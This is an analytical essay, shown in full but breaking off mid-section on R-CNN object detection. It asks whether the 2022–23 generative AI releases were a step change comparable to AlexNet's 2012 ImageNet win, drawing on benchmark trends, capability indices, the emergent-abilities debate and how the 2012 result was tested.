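# Was the 2022–23 generative AI wave another ImageNet moment? How to judge whether early AI demos will generalise

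## The 2012 ImageNet result, the 2022–23 wave and the question that links them

Generative AI models, which produce text, images, code or other content on request, reached a mass public between spring 2022 and March 2023. The releases began with image generators and continued with ChatGPT, then GPT-4 and its rivals. Some analysts compared this wave with AlexNet's success in 2012, when the neural network won the yearly ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin and its method then spread through computing. Anyone who calls a result an "ImageNet moment" expects the technique behind it to work well beyond the cases demonstrated.

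### What the contest asked of its entrants

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, started building it at Princeton in 2007 and released it in 2009. She and a student first estimated that labelling the images would take more than 18 years. They cut this to two years by paying workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Few colleagues took much notice of ImageNet, so in 2010 Li turned part of it into a competition. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* tells this history.

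*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition's rules. Each team received about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The categories were narrow, and from 2012 they included 120 breeds of dog. The team's program then had to label 100,000 photographs that were not in the training set (150,000 in the first year). The organisers withheld the correct labels and did the scoring themselves, so no team could tune its program to the answers.

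Programs were scored by their top-5 error. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and it made an error only if none of them matched the official one. The organisers allowed five guesses because a program might correctly name an object other than the labelled one. With more than a million images, they could label only one object in each, and a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.5%.

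### Learned features and hand-designed ones

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. In the first, formulas written by researchers turned an image into a list of features, for instance by summarising the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch. In the second, a statistical method learned from the labelled photographs which combinations of features went with which category, using only the information the formulas had kept.

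A neural network learns both stages. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives a labelled image and produces a probability for every category. The backpropagation algorithm then works backwards from the last layer and calculates, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would have brought the output closer to the correct label. It changes every weight slightly in that direction, and the process repeats over millions of images. Early layers tend to detect edges and simple shapes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and later layers combine these into faces or whole objects, without a programmer specifying what each layer should detect.

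In 2012, neural networks were an unfashionable way to build a vision system. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In a later preface to the paper, they recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by the researcher Yann LeCun because it used neural networks. The reviewers objected that such a paper gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

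### The 2012 result

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection, a much larger set than the contest supplied. With the supplied data alone, an average of five networks reached 16.4%, which Russakovsky and colleagues list as the official result. A single network reached 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

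The table lists the 2012 result alongside those of the other winners. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers, and those for 2015 and 2017 come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
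| 2012 | AlexNet | Deep neural network | 15.3% (16.4% with contest data only) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Deep neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deep neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Deep neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Deep neural network | 2.25% |

Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points. In 2012 the runner-up to AlexNet did no better than the 2011 winner, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because the organisers had changed some categories. By 2013 most entrants had switched to deep neural networks, and by 2015 the winner made fewer errors than a trained person, whose error rate the textbook puts at about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

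Little of the underlying idea was new. LeCun had built networks of the same type in the 1990s, and banks used them to read cheques. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's design differed from those networks mainly in size. A LeCun network of 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, and AlexNet had 60 million. A network that large needs a great many examples, which Li's collection supplied. With too few, it will memorise its training images and fail on new ones.

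It also needs a great deal of arithmetic. Manufacturers designed graphics chips to draw video games, which means doing many small calculations at once, and the training of neural networks breaks up into similar calculations. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia released software that let programmers use these chips for other purposes. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. The Toronto team wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve the results with no further invention. The later rows of the table at least partly support this, though later winners also changed the design of the networks. Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence in October 2012, where researchers debated how much it proved.

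### How a language model and an image generator work

AlexNet and the systems of 2022 both learn by adjusting weights, but AlexNet labels pictures, while the 2022 systems produce new text or pictures.

A language model predicts the next word (strictly, the next word fragment). Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2023) gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which the model should give "sugar" a high probability. To write a whole answer, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. Training data is much easier to get than it was for ImageNet, where someone had to label every photograph, because the next word in ordinary text is already there to check the prediction against. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could therefore train its model GPT-3 on around 500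 billion words in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

This first stage, on a large general body of data, is called pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) added a second stage, in which people it calls "AI trainers" wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers from the model. Further training then pushed the model towards the kind of answer they had ranked highly. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that this stage has no "source of truth". A fluent but false answer can therefore score well, and OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

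Most of the image generators of 2022 used a technique called diffusion. In training, a program adds random specks to a picture, step by step, until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. The training pictures have captions, and the web has billions of such pictures. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the words of the request. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) gives the example of a request for "goldfish slurping Coca-Cola on a beach". The model had surely trained on pictures of goldfish, beaches and Coca-Cola, but probably not on one of all three together, and it still produced one. Combinations like this were a large part of what impressed people. Researchers were still studying where the novelty comes from in 2025, when two physicists traced it to technical imperfections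 in the removal of noise, as Live Science reported in *Researchers uncover hidden ingredients behind AI creativity*.

### The releases of 2022 and early 2023

OpenAI showed its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group in the spring of 2022. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list, according to *DALL·E now available in beta* (OpenAI, 2022). On 22 August, Stability AI released a rival, Stable Diffusion, as a free download that anyone with a suitable graphics card could run at home. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison called the things people were building with it "absolutely astonishing" in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), but he was uneasy that the model had learned from artists' work without their consent. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September, and by 3 November it reported more than 3 million users and 4 million images a day in *DALL·E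 API now available in public beta* (2022).

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). More than a million people tried it within a week.

Opinion split quickly, and Axios' *Generative AI's hype explosion*, from January 2023, reports both sides. Many observers expected a shift as large as the smartphone or the web, investors had put over $2 billion into generative AI during 2022, and managers at Google had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. But Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT's answers because they were so often confident and wrong, and New York City's schools had blocked the chatbot.

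GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Microsoft then revealed that the chatbot in its Bing search engine had been running on an early version for five weeks. In its announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted that day, OpenAI said that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests but was less capable than people in many real situations. Some reactions were cooler than those to ChatGPT. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, ran a piece on GPT-4 under the words "evolution not revolution".

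### Evans's question

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the technology analyst Benedict Evans published an essay called *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment*. Evans recalled that in 2012 people in technology saw "a step change in what we could do with software", one that would reach far beyond "cool demos for recognising cat pictures". He suggested that generative models might be at a similar moment, and asked, "How does this generalise?"

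Evans based the parallel on a change of method. People can easily tell a cat from a dog but find it hard to describe how, so attempts to write down the rules had never worked well. With machine learning, the computer instead found the pattern from a million examples of each. The change was less clear-cut in the contest itself, where the winning systems of 2010 and 2011 already learned from examples in their second stage. On Evans's account, generative models run the process in reverse and make something new that fits a pattern. After 2012, companies had asked which of their problems they could turn into pattern recognition. Evans proposed that they now ask which they could turn into pattern generation, and how much error each use could tolerate.

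The essay's most useful observation for a forecaster is that, a decade after AlexNet, every big company used machine learning, mostly for tasks nothing like labelling photographs. If generative AI followed the same pattern, its important uses would look nothing like the poems and pictures people were sharing in December 2022, and the quality of those demos would be a poor guide to those uses.

"Generalise" has at least three meanings here. A system can work on new examples of the same task, which the ImageNet contest measured. It can also work on different tasks, or keep working in real use, with paying customers and consequences. Evans mostly meant the second and third, and success in the first sense guarantees neither.

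The comparison with 2012 also raises two separate questions. The first is whether the 2022–23 wave was a step change, meaning a jump that people would not have expected from past progress. This is a question about what happened, and by the end of 2026 there are four years of evidence on it. The answer depends on what one measures. Public attention jumped over about a week in December 2022. A jump in what the models could do is much harder to date, because GPT-3 was already two years old by then and the model OpenAI made into ChatGPT had finished training early in 2022.

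The other question is how anyone could have told at the time. A forecast can come true even if the reasons for it were bad, so hindsight does not settle this. Axios pointed out that the excitement over generative AI resembled recent surges around Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet on the technology behind cryptocurrencies) and the metaverse, both of which were faltering by January 2023. An investor who went by excitement would have backed all three. Telling them apart required better evidence. A demo, meaning a success whose inputs, conditions or number of attempts the viewer does not control, is weak evidence for this purpose. Anyone could test ChatGPT, but many people first met it through answers that others had chosen to share. OpenAI warned at the launch that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then get it right after a slight rewording of the question.

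## Deciding what would count as a step change

People who called the 2022–23 wave a step change meant at least three different things. Some meant that scores had jumped above their past trend. Some meant that one method could now do many more tasks, with little extra work for each. Others meant that a general-purpose technology had arrived, which would spread through the economy and prompt inventions in the industries that used it.

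Any of these can hold without the others. A chess program may far exceed the trend in chess ratings and still only play chess. A method may attempt a thousand tasks but do most of them too badly for anyone to pay for the results. A technology can reach every industry through decades of steady improvement, without a sudden jump. Test scores mainly help to judge the claim about trends, so a forecaster interested in the economy needs other evidence.

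### The size of the AlexNet jump

The ImageNet contest produced one roughly comparable score a year, so it is a good example of how a claim about trends works. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of AI Impacts' wider search for sudden leaps in technology, converts the 2012 result into years of progress at the earlier rate.

The best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. It fell by 2.4 points in the first year and by 9.4 points in the second. At 2.4 points a year, a fall of 9.4 points would take 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was about 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend, which matches the 3 years that AI Impacts reports.

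Raw error is a doubtful scale for judging a step change, because a percentage point is harder to gain when few errors remain. Going from 50% to 49% removes 2% of the mistakes, while going from 2% to 1% removes half. One option is to use the logarithm of the error, which makes every halving count the same. Another is to use the reciprocal (one divided by the error), which gives the number of photographs a program labels per mistake. AI Impacts considers both more plausible than the raw figure.

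| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Second gain in years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

So the jump equalled about 3, 4 or 6 years of steady progress, depending on the scale, even though the programs and photographs are the same. No further measurement could settle which answer is right, because each scale depends on an assumption about what steady progress looks like.

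AlexNet's error rate is usually given as 15.3%, but AI Impacts used the 16.4% listed in the organisers' table of results. The 16.4% figure is also fairer here, because the 15.3% result relied partly on photographs from outside the contest's training set. Using 15.3% would put AlexNet about 3.4, 4.9 or 7.1 years ahead.

A bigger weakness is that the trend before AlexNet rests on only two points. A straight line fits any two points, so they can't show whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the results. AlexNet's lead on raw error would shrink to 1.8 years if the 2010 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, and grow to 5.7 years if it had been one point lower.

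Anyone setting a threshold for a step change should first check that a system could reach it. AI Impacts was looking for jumps worth more than ten years of progress, and AlexNet, the standard example of a step change, fell short on every scale. On raw error, no program could have passed. A perfect score in 2012 would have cut the error rate by 25.8 points, which is 10.75 years of progress at the old rate, or 9.75 after subtracting the one year of progress that was already expected. To pass on the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have needed an error just below 10%, and on the reciprocal scale about 13%.

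Comparing the teams within 2012 gives stronger evidence that something unusual happened that year, and it doesn't rely on a trend. Every other team had an error above 25%. They had the same photographs and deadline as the winner, so an easier contest or a good year for the whole field can't easily explain the gap.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the missing trend

No contest ran unchanged from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023. The nearest substitute is a composite score from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the score, which draws on nearly 40 benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule).

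Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so a composite of this kind estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A good result on a hard test then counts for more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a related index for mathematics, in which the chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)). θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The scale is then adjusted so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

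An index point has no natural size, which was also the problem with AlexNet's error rate. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model sets the spacing between scores. We can still ask whether a new AI model beat the trend on this scale, but a different scale might give a different answer.

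The useful scores for the period around ChatGPT come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which extends the index back to December 2021.

| Model | Release date in the data | Index score | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80–112 |
| Megatron-Turing (Microsoft and Nvidia) | January 2022 | 110.0 | 94–127 |
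| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |

These figures support the view that ChatGPT mainly made existing ability accessible. GPT-3.5, the family of models behind it, appears in the data more than eight months before the chatbot launched. On the central estimates, the largest gain among OpenAI's three models came with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, when the general public took little notice. Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly new and that other laboratories had similar systems. The index may miss the training that turned a model that merely continued text into one that answered questions politely and kept track of a conversation. Benchmarks don't measure ease of use, which was the novelty for most people.

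GPT-4 is the harder case. It scored 7.2 points above GPT-3.5 almost exactly a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024, with a plausible range of 6 to 11. By that standard GPT-4 was not a jump, because its gain was slightly below the estimated average for a year.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 8.3-point trend includes GPT-4 and the year after it, whereas the AlexNet test used only earlier results. Up to and including GPT-3.5, this dataset covers only three months, during which the best score rose by 14.6 points, from 104.0 to 118.6. At that rate, GPT-4 would have gained about 55 points. Epoch AI left out 2019 and 2020 because only two models from those years had enough scores, and it warns against relying on single estimates from before 2023. The prior trend for 2022–23 is therefore less reliable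 than the two points available for AlexNet.

A different measure supports the view that GPT-4 was a real jump. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are largely programming. According to METR figures reproduced by Epoch AI, the horizon is 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. It doubled twice in the 1.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, then just over three times in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. At the earlier rate, the second increase would have taken 2.8 years, so GPT-4 was nearly two years ahead of the trend. This calculation dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, although the version METR tested came out in September 2023. Like the AlexNet calculation, it also relies on a trend with two points.

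GPT-4 also led its rivals, which is the kind of evidence that held up best for AlexNet. In newer index data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores 126.2, and the best model from any other company in the rest of 2023 scores 121.1. No other company's model passed it until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, by only 0.3 points. A lead of nearly a year suggests that OpenAI had done something others could not quickly copy. It could also reflect a willingness to spend more, since the companies competing in 2023 did not have equal resources, whereas all the ImageNet teams had the same supplied photographs.

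The evidence suggests that GPT-4 was ahead of trend on longer programming tasks and ahead of its competitors generally, but it does not establish a sudden rise in overall ability. The evidence for a jump in ability with ChatGPT is even weaker.

### Where later data does show a break

The same index gives a clearer signal two years later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 show that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. The trend line for models without this feature stood at 134.3 that month, so o1 was more than a year ahead.

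Researchers can draw these lines in many ways, and a curve chosen to fit the past may forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore tested eight curve shapes in its April 2026 report. It fitted each to the early part of the data, checked its predictions against models released over the following months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: the capability index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and faster improvement, at roughly two to three times the earlier rate.

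On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not trained them for that setting. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can exploit this. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

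The date of the break is also uncertain. The earlier analysis, which used data to the end of 2025, put it in April 2024, before any reasoning model came out, with a range from March 2023 to August 2024. That method assumed one sharp change of pace, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work behind the index, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

Public reaction is a poor guide to whether a step change has happened. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, yet its score of 150 is within a tenth of a point of the trend line Epoch AI later fitted to the reasoning models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the disappointment had won new followers for their more sceptical view. They found this strange and wondered how good people's evidence was if one product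 update could change their minds, a doubt that also applies to the enthusiasm after ChatGPT.

### Jumps that the scoring rule creates

While these models were coming out, researchers were having a related debate about "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On several tasks, including arithmetic, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size, then did well. If abilities appear this way, nobody can forecast them by extending a curve, and the next model might have abilities that nobody predicted.

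Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer earns a mark, its expected score is p multiplied by itself five times:

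| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

When an arithmetic answer earns credit only if every digit is right, a model can improve steadily on each digit while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for partly correct answers, the gains became smoother and easier to predict. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more harshly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

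This weakens the claim that nobody could have seen the jumps coming, but it casts much less doubt on the jumps themselves. Someone who needs a sum done needs every digit right, so a model that gets each digit right 95% of the time is useful to them where one at 50% was worthless. The smooth measure helps forecasters because it can show improvement while the score users care about is still near zero, but only if someone is already tracking it and knows roughly where usefulness begins.

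The emergence dispute was also about model size, whereas a step change happens over time. Epoch AI's data suggest that GPT-4 took around 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, though the estimate for GPT-4 is rough. Gains from such an increase might match what a curve relating computation to ability predicts and still feel abrupt to the public, who see models one release at a time.

### One method, many more tasks

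Most of the excitement of 2022–23 was about the range of tasks AI could do, which a trend line hardly captures. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* summarises a useful way to describe this range, from Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*. They see "a gradual increase in generality" rather than a sharp division between "general" AI and the rest. They picture a ladder on which each rung removes some of the work that a new task requires.

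The earliest computing devices each did one job, such as tabulating a census, and a new job required a new machine. With a general-purpose computer, a new job required only new software. Machine learning removed much of the programming, but people still had to assemble a dataset and choose a suitable learning algorithm. With a pretrained language model such as GPT-4, the user can skip the dataset too and describe the task in plain English.

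Anyone can therefore test a new system by picking tasks its makers did not have in mind and measuring how much work it takes to get from one to the next. A company that wanted to sort customer complaints with the methods of 2012 had to gather and label examples, train a model and check it. If it later wanted to sort job applications, it had to do much of this again, though it could sometimes reuse part of what a network had already learned. In 2023 it could try both tasks in an afternoon by writing an instruction for each.

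The 2023 New Atlantis essay *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, by someone who had worked on Cyc, makes a longer comparison. Cyc is a decades-old project to give computers common sense by writing it down as explicit rules. The test question was "How tall was the president when JFK was born?" Search engines of the time usually answered 49 feet, the elevation of the town where Kennedy was born. Cyc could work out the correct answer, 5 feet 11 inches, which was Woodrow Wilson's height. But it depended on some 15 million rules and assertions and, by its company's count, 2,000 person-years of work, and someone still had to translate the question into its logical language. ChatGPT usually answered such questions correctly when they were asked in ordinary English, and nobody had entered the facts by hand.

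The essay concedes that ChatGPT contradicts itself and invents sources, and that Cyc still has an advantage where reasoning must be reliable. The range test misleads mainly by counting the work of getting a first answer but not the work of checking it. If someone has to verify every answer, some of the labour that the ladder removed comes back.

The date of the new rung also makes it hard to place a step change in 2022. Users could already give GPT-3 a task in words in 2020, often with a few worked examples, though it was clumsier than later models and failed more often. On this measure, the method changed first and became good enough for general use over the next three years, which looks more like gradual improvement than a step change. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody knows how many rungs remain or whether current work will reach the next one.

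### The economists' criteria

Economists require more of a "general-purpose technology" than a wide range. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the criteria in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them as a checklist in their comparison of electricity with information technology. The technology should spread to most sectors of the economy, keep getting better and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make it easier to invent and produce new products and processes.

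All three describe what happens over years, so nobody could have observed them in December 2022. A forecaster then could only look for early signs, such as falling prices, use in unrelated industries, or firms reorganising their work around the technology. Even decades of experience may not settle the question. In 2000, decades after businesses began buying computers, the economist Robert Gordon was still arguing that information technology did not measure up to electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau, by contrast, concluded that the electricity and IT eras were similar.

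A method's range of uses is easily confused with its economic importance. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* says that pretrained models turned AI "from an application to a general-purpose technology" that people can configure for specific uses. Researchers can check in a laboratory whether a method is configurable, but whether most sectors adopt it and invent new things with it depends on prices, habits, regulation and how many errors are acceptable in each use.

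In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan describes adoption as happening in stages. A method such as the large language model comes first. Companies then build products on it, such as code editors, and after that people adopt the products and adapt how they work. Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. Evidence of adoption therefore has to come from how firms and workers behave.

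### Who was claiming what

The optimists of 2022–23 were mostly talking about range and economic reach. Evans asked how far pattern generation would spread across the problems companies have, and his argument would be only slightly weaker if GPT-4 turned out to be exactly on trend. The New Atlantis based its case on how many different things one system could do. It contrasted this with Tesla's driving software, which could not run an air-traffic control centre with only basic tweaks. The observers in Axios's report who expected another smartphone or web were predicting a general-purpose technology, and their evidence mostly concerned range. OpenAI, however, was making a claim about scores when it announced "human-level performance" on professional tests.

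The sceptics' objections varied more. LeCun complained that the techniques were not new, and The Conversation headlined its piece "evolution not revolution", disputing that there had been a jump. Both objections are compatible with everything Evans wrote, since AlexNet was also largely a bigger version of LeCun's own networks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a more direct challenge in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), arguing that larger models would remain untrustworthy and that the approach suited tasks where rough results were enough and little was at stake. If he had been right, range would have been of limited use and the economic effect would have stayed small. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to judging range from demos. He warned in 2023 that when people see a machine perform a task well once, they assume it has the general competence a person would need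 to do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor fit neither camp. They put pretrained models on a new rung of the ladder and said they were excited about generative AI's potential, but they expected its effects to arrive slowly, because much of what people know is unwritten and a system can learn it only through long contact with the real world. Their example was self-driving cars, which had working prototypes by the late 2010s but took years longer than experts had expected to handle the rare situations that come up on real streets.

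## How researchers tested whether the 2012 result would generalise

The computer-vision researchers who met in Florence in October 2012 knew that AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest by about ten points, but they disagreed about what this implied. Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, who was there, described the debate nearly five years later in Communications of the ACM. He had been a sceptic, and had told Hinton that only results on the real-world image collections already in use would convince the field.

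Malik recalls three questions from the workshop. The first was whether success at labelling whole photographs would extend to other tasks, such as finding each object in a picture. The second was whether other groups could reproduce the result or whether it was fragile. The third was about training, which can stop at a set of weights that is only better than similar sets, so nobody could guarantee that the weights it found would be good. According to Malik, sceptics and believers both went back to their laboratories to find out, and the evidence was "quite clear" within a year or two.

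### What speech and chemistry already showed

A judge in November 2012 could learn something without waiting for those experiments, because researchers had already tried deep networks outside vision.

The best evidence came from speech recognition. Speech recognisers of the time had one part that matched short slices of sound to the basic sounds of the language, and others that estimated which sequences of words were likely. Researchers replaced the first part with a deep network and left most of the rest alone. Results published that month came from three research groups and covered five tasks. On recorded telephone conversations, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, and a network trained on 309 hours of speech did as well as the older method with 2,000 hours. On spoken queries to Google, errors fell by 23%. The gains were smaller on broadcast news, where the error rate fell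 from 18.8% to 17.5%, and on YouTube videos, where it fell from 52.3% to 47.6%.

The public learned of this work through a demo, which Markoff (2012) described in the New York Times article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*. Richard Rashid, Microsoft's top scientist, gave a lecture in Tianjin while a program displayed his words in English, then spoke them in Mandarin in an imitation of his voice. The audience was stunned, but by Rashid's own figures the software was "still far from perfect". It got one word in seven or eight wrong, down from one in four or five. The article is about deep learning and appeared six weeks after the Florence workshop, but it never mentions AlexNet's victory.

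It devotes more space to a contest run by the drug company Merck. Entrants received 15 datasets, each covering thousands of molecules, and had to predict how active each molecule would be in laboratory tests. A team of Hinton's students won, despite entering at the last minute and building their software without any specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. The head of Kaggle, the company that hosted the contest, told Markoff that nobody would have expected deep learning to win on so little data.

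As in the ImageNet contest, all the teams worked from the same data, so their choice of method mattered a great deal. *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014) put the winners' gain at about 15% over Merck's in-house method. Many drug researchers were unimpressed. According to *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (Ramsundar, Kearnes and colleagues, 2015), they mainly objected that a good result on only 15 datasets might be luck and that the improvement was too small to justify a more complicated method.

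In the talk *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure*, Merck statistician Ma (2018) reports an average correlation between predicted and measured activity of 0.65 for Merck's method and 0.70 for deep learning. The contest's measure was close to the square of this correlation. Squaring the two averages gives 0.42 and 0.49, a rise of 16%. "A 15% improvement" and a 0.05 rise in correlation therefore describe roughly the same result, and someone who hears only one of them may misjudge its size.

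Merck then tested whether the 2012 result was luck. *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* (2017) reports that in a 2015 Merck study on a larger collection, deep networks outperformed the older method in most cases. The complaint about size lasted longer. In 2018 Ma still called deep learning an "evolutionary solution" for this problem and asked whether a revolutionary one would have to be as reproducible as a laboratory measurement.

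Ma also offers a reason for the modest gain. In vision, the network's great advantage was learning its own features from raw pixels. In Merck's contest, chemists' software had already reduced the molecules to lists of descriptors, which left the network less to discover. Later results from Ramsundar and colleagues fit this explanation. They scored methods on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. On their largest group of useful datasets, a network trained on one drug target at a time scored 0.795, and a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.800. Only a network trained on more than 200 targets together did clearly better, at 0.873, and what it learned was of limited help with targets it had not trained on.

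By the end of 2012, the method had worked in three fields, with large gains in two of them. This was good evidence that it would spread to other problems with raw signals and plenty of labelled examples, but much weaker evidence that it would spread to other kinds of problems.

### Object detection and R-CNN

Labelling a photograph "dog" is easier than object detection, which requires drawing a box around each of the three dogs in it. The field's standard test for object detection was PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes with 20 types of object. Progress on PASCAL VOC was slow from 2010 to 2012.

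Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, set out to settle the argument from Florence, which they boiled down to whether the ImageNet results would carry over to PASCAL VOC. Malik was one of the co-authors. Their system, R-CNN, handles a picture in four steps:

1. An existing program called selective search picks out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of some kind. It does not try to say which kind.
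2. The system stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and feeds it to a copy of AlexNet. It ignores the network's guess at a category and keeps the 4,096 numbers from a layer near the end, which serve as a description of the region.
3. For each type of object, a simple classifier turns this description into a score. There is one classifier for dogs, another for bicycles, and so on.
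4. Many regions overlap, so the system throws away any that overlap too much with a higher-scoring region of the same type. An optional last stage nudges the edges of each remaining box.

PASCAL VOC had far too few labelled boxes to train a network of AlexNet's size, so the Berkeley team first trained the network on the ImageNet contest's photographs, using only their category labels. They then replaced its last layer with one for the 20 PASCAL object types and "background", and continued training in smaller steps on regions from PASCAL pictures. This second stage is called fine-tuning.

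PASCAL VOC counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the total area the two cover. A program that reports only its most confident detections will miss objects, while one that reports every candidate will raise false alarms. The main score, mean average precision, summarises accuracy across this range and averages it over the 20 types of object.

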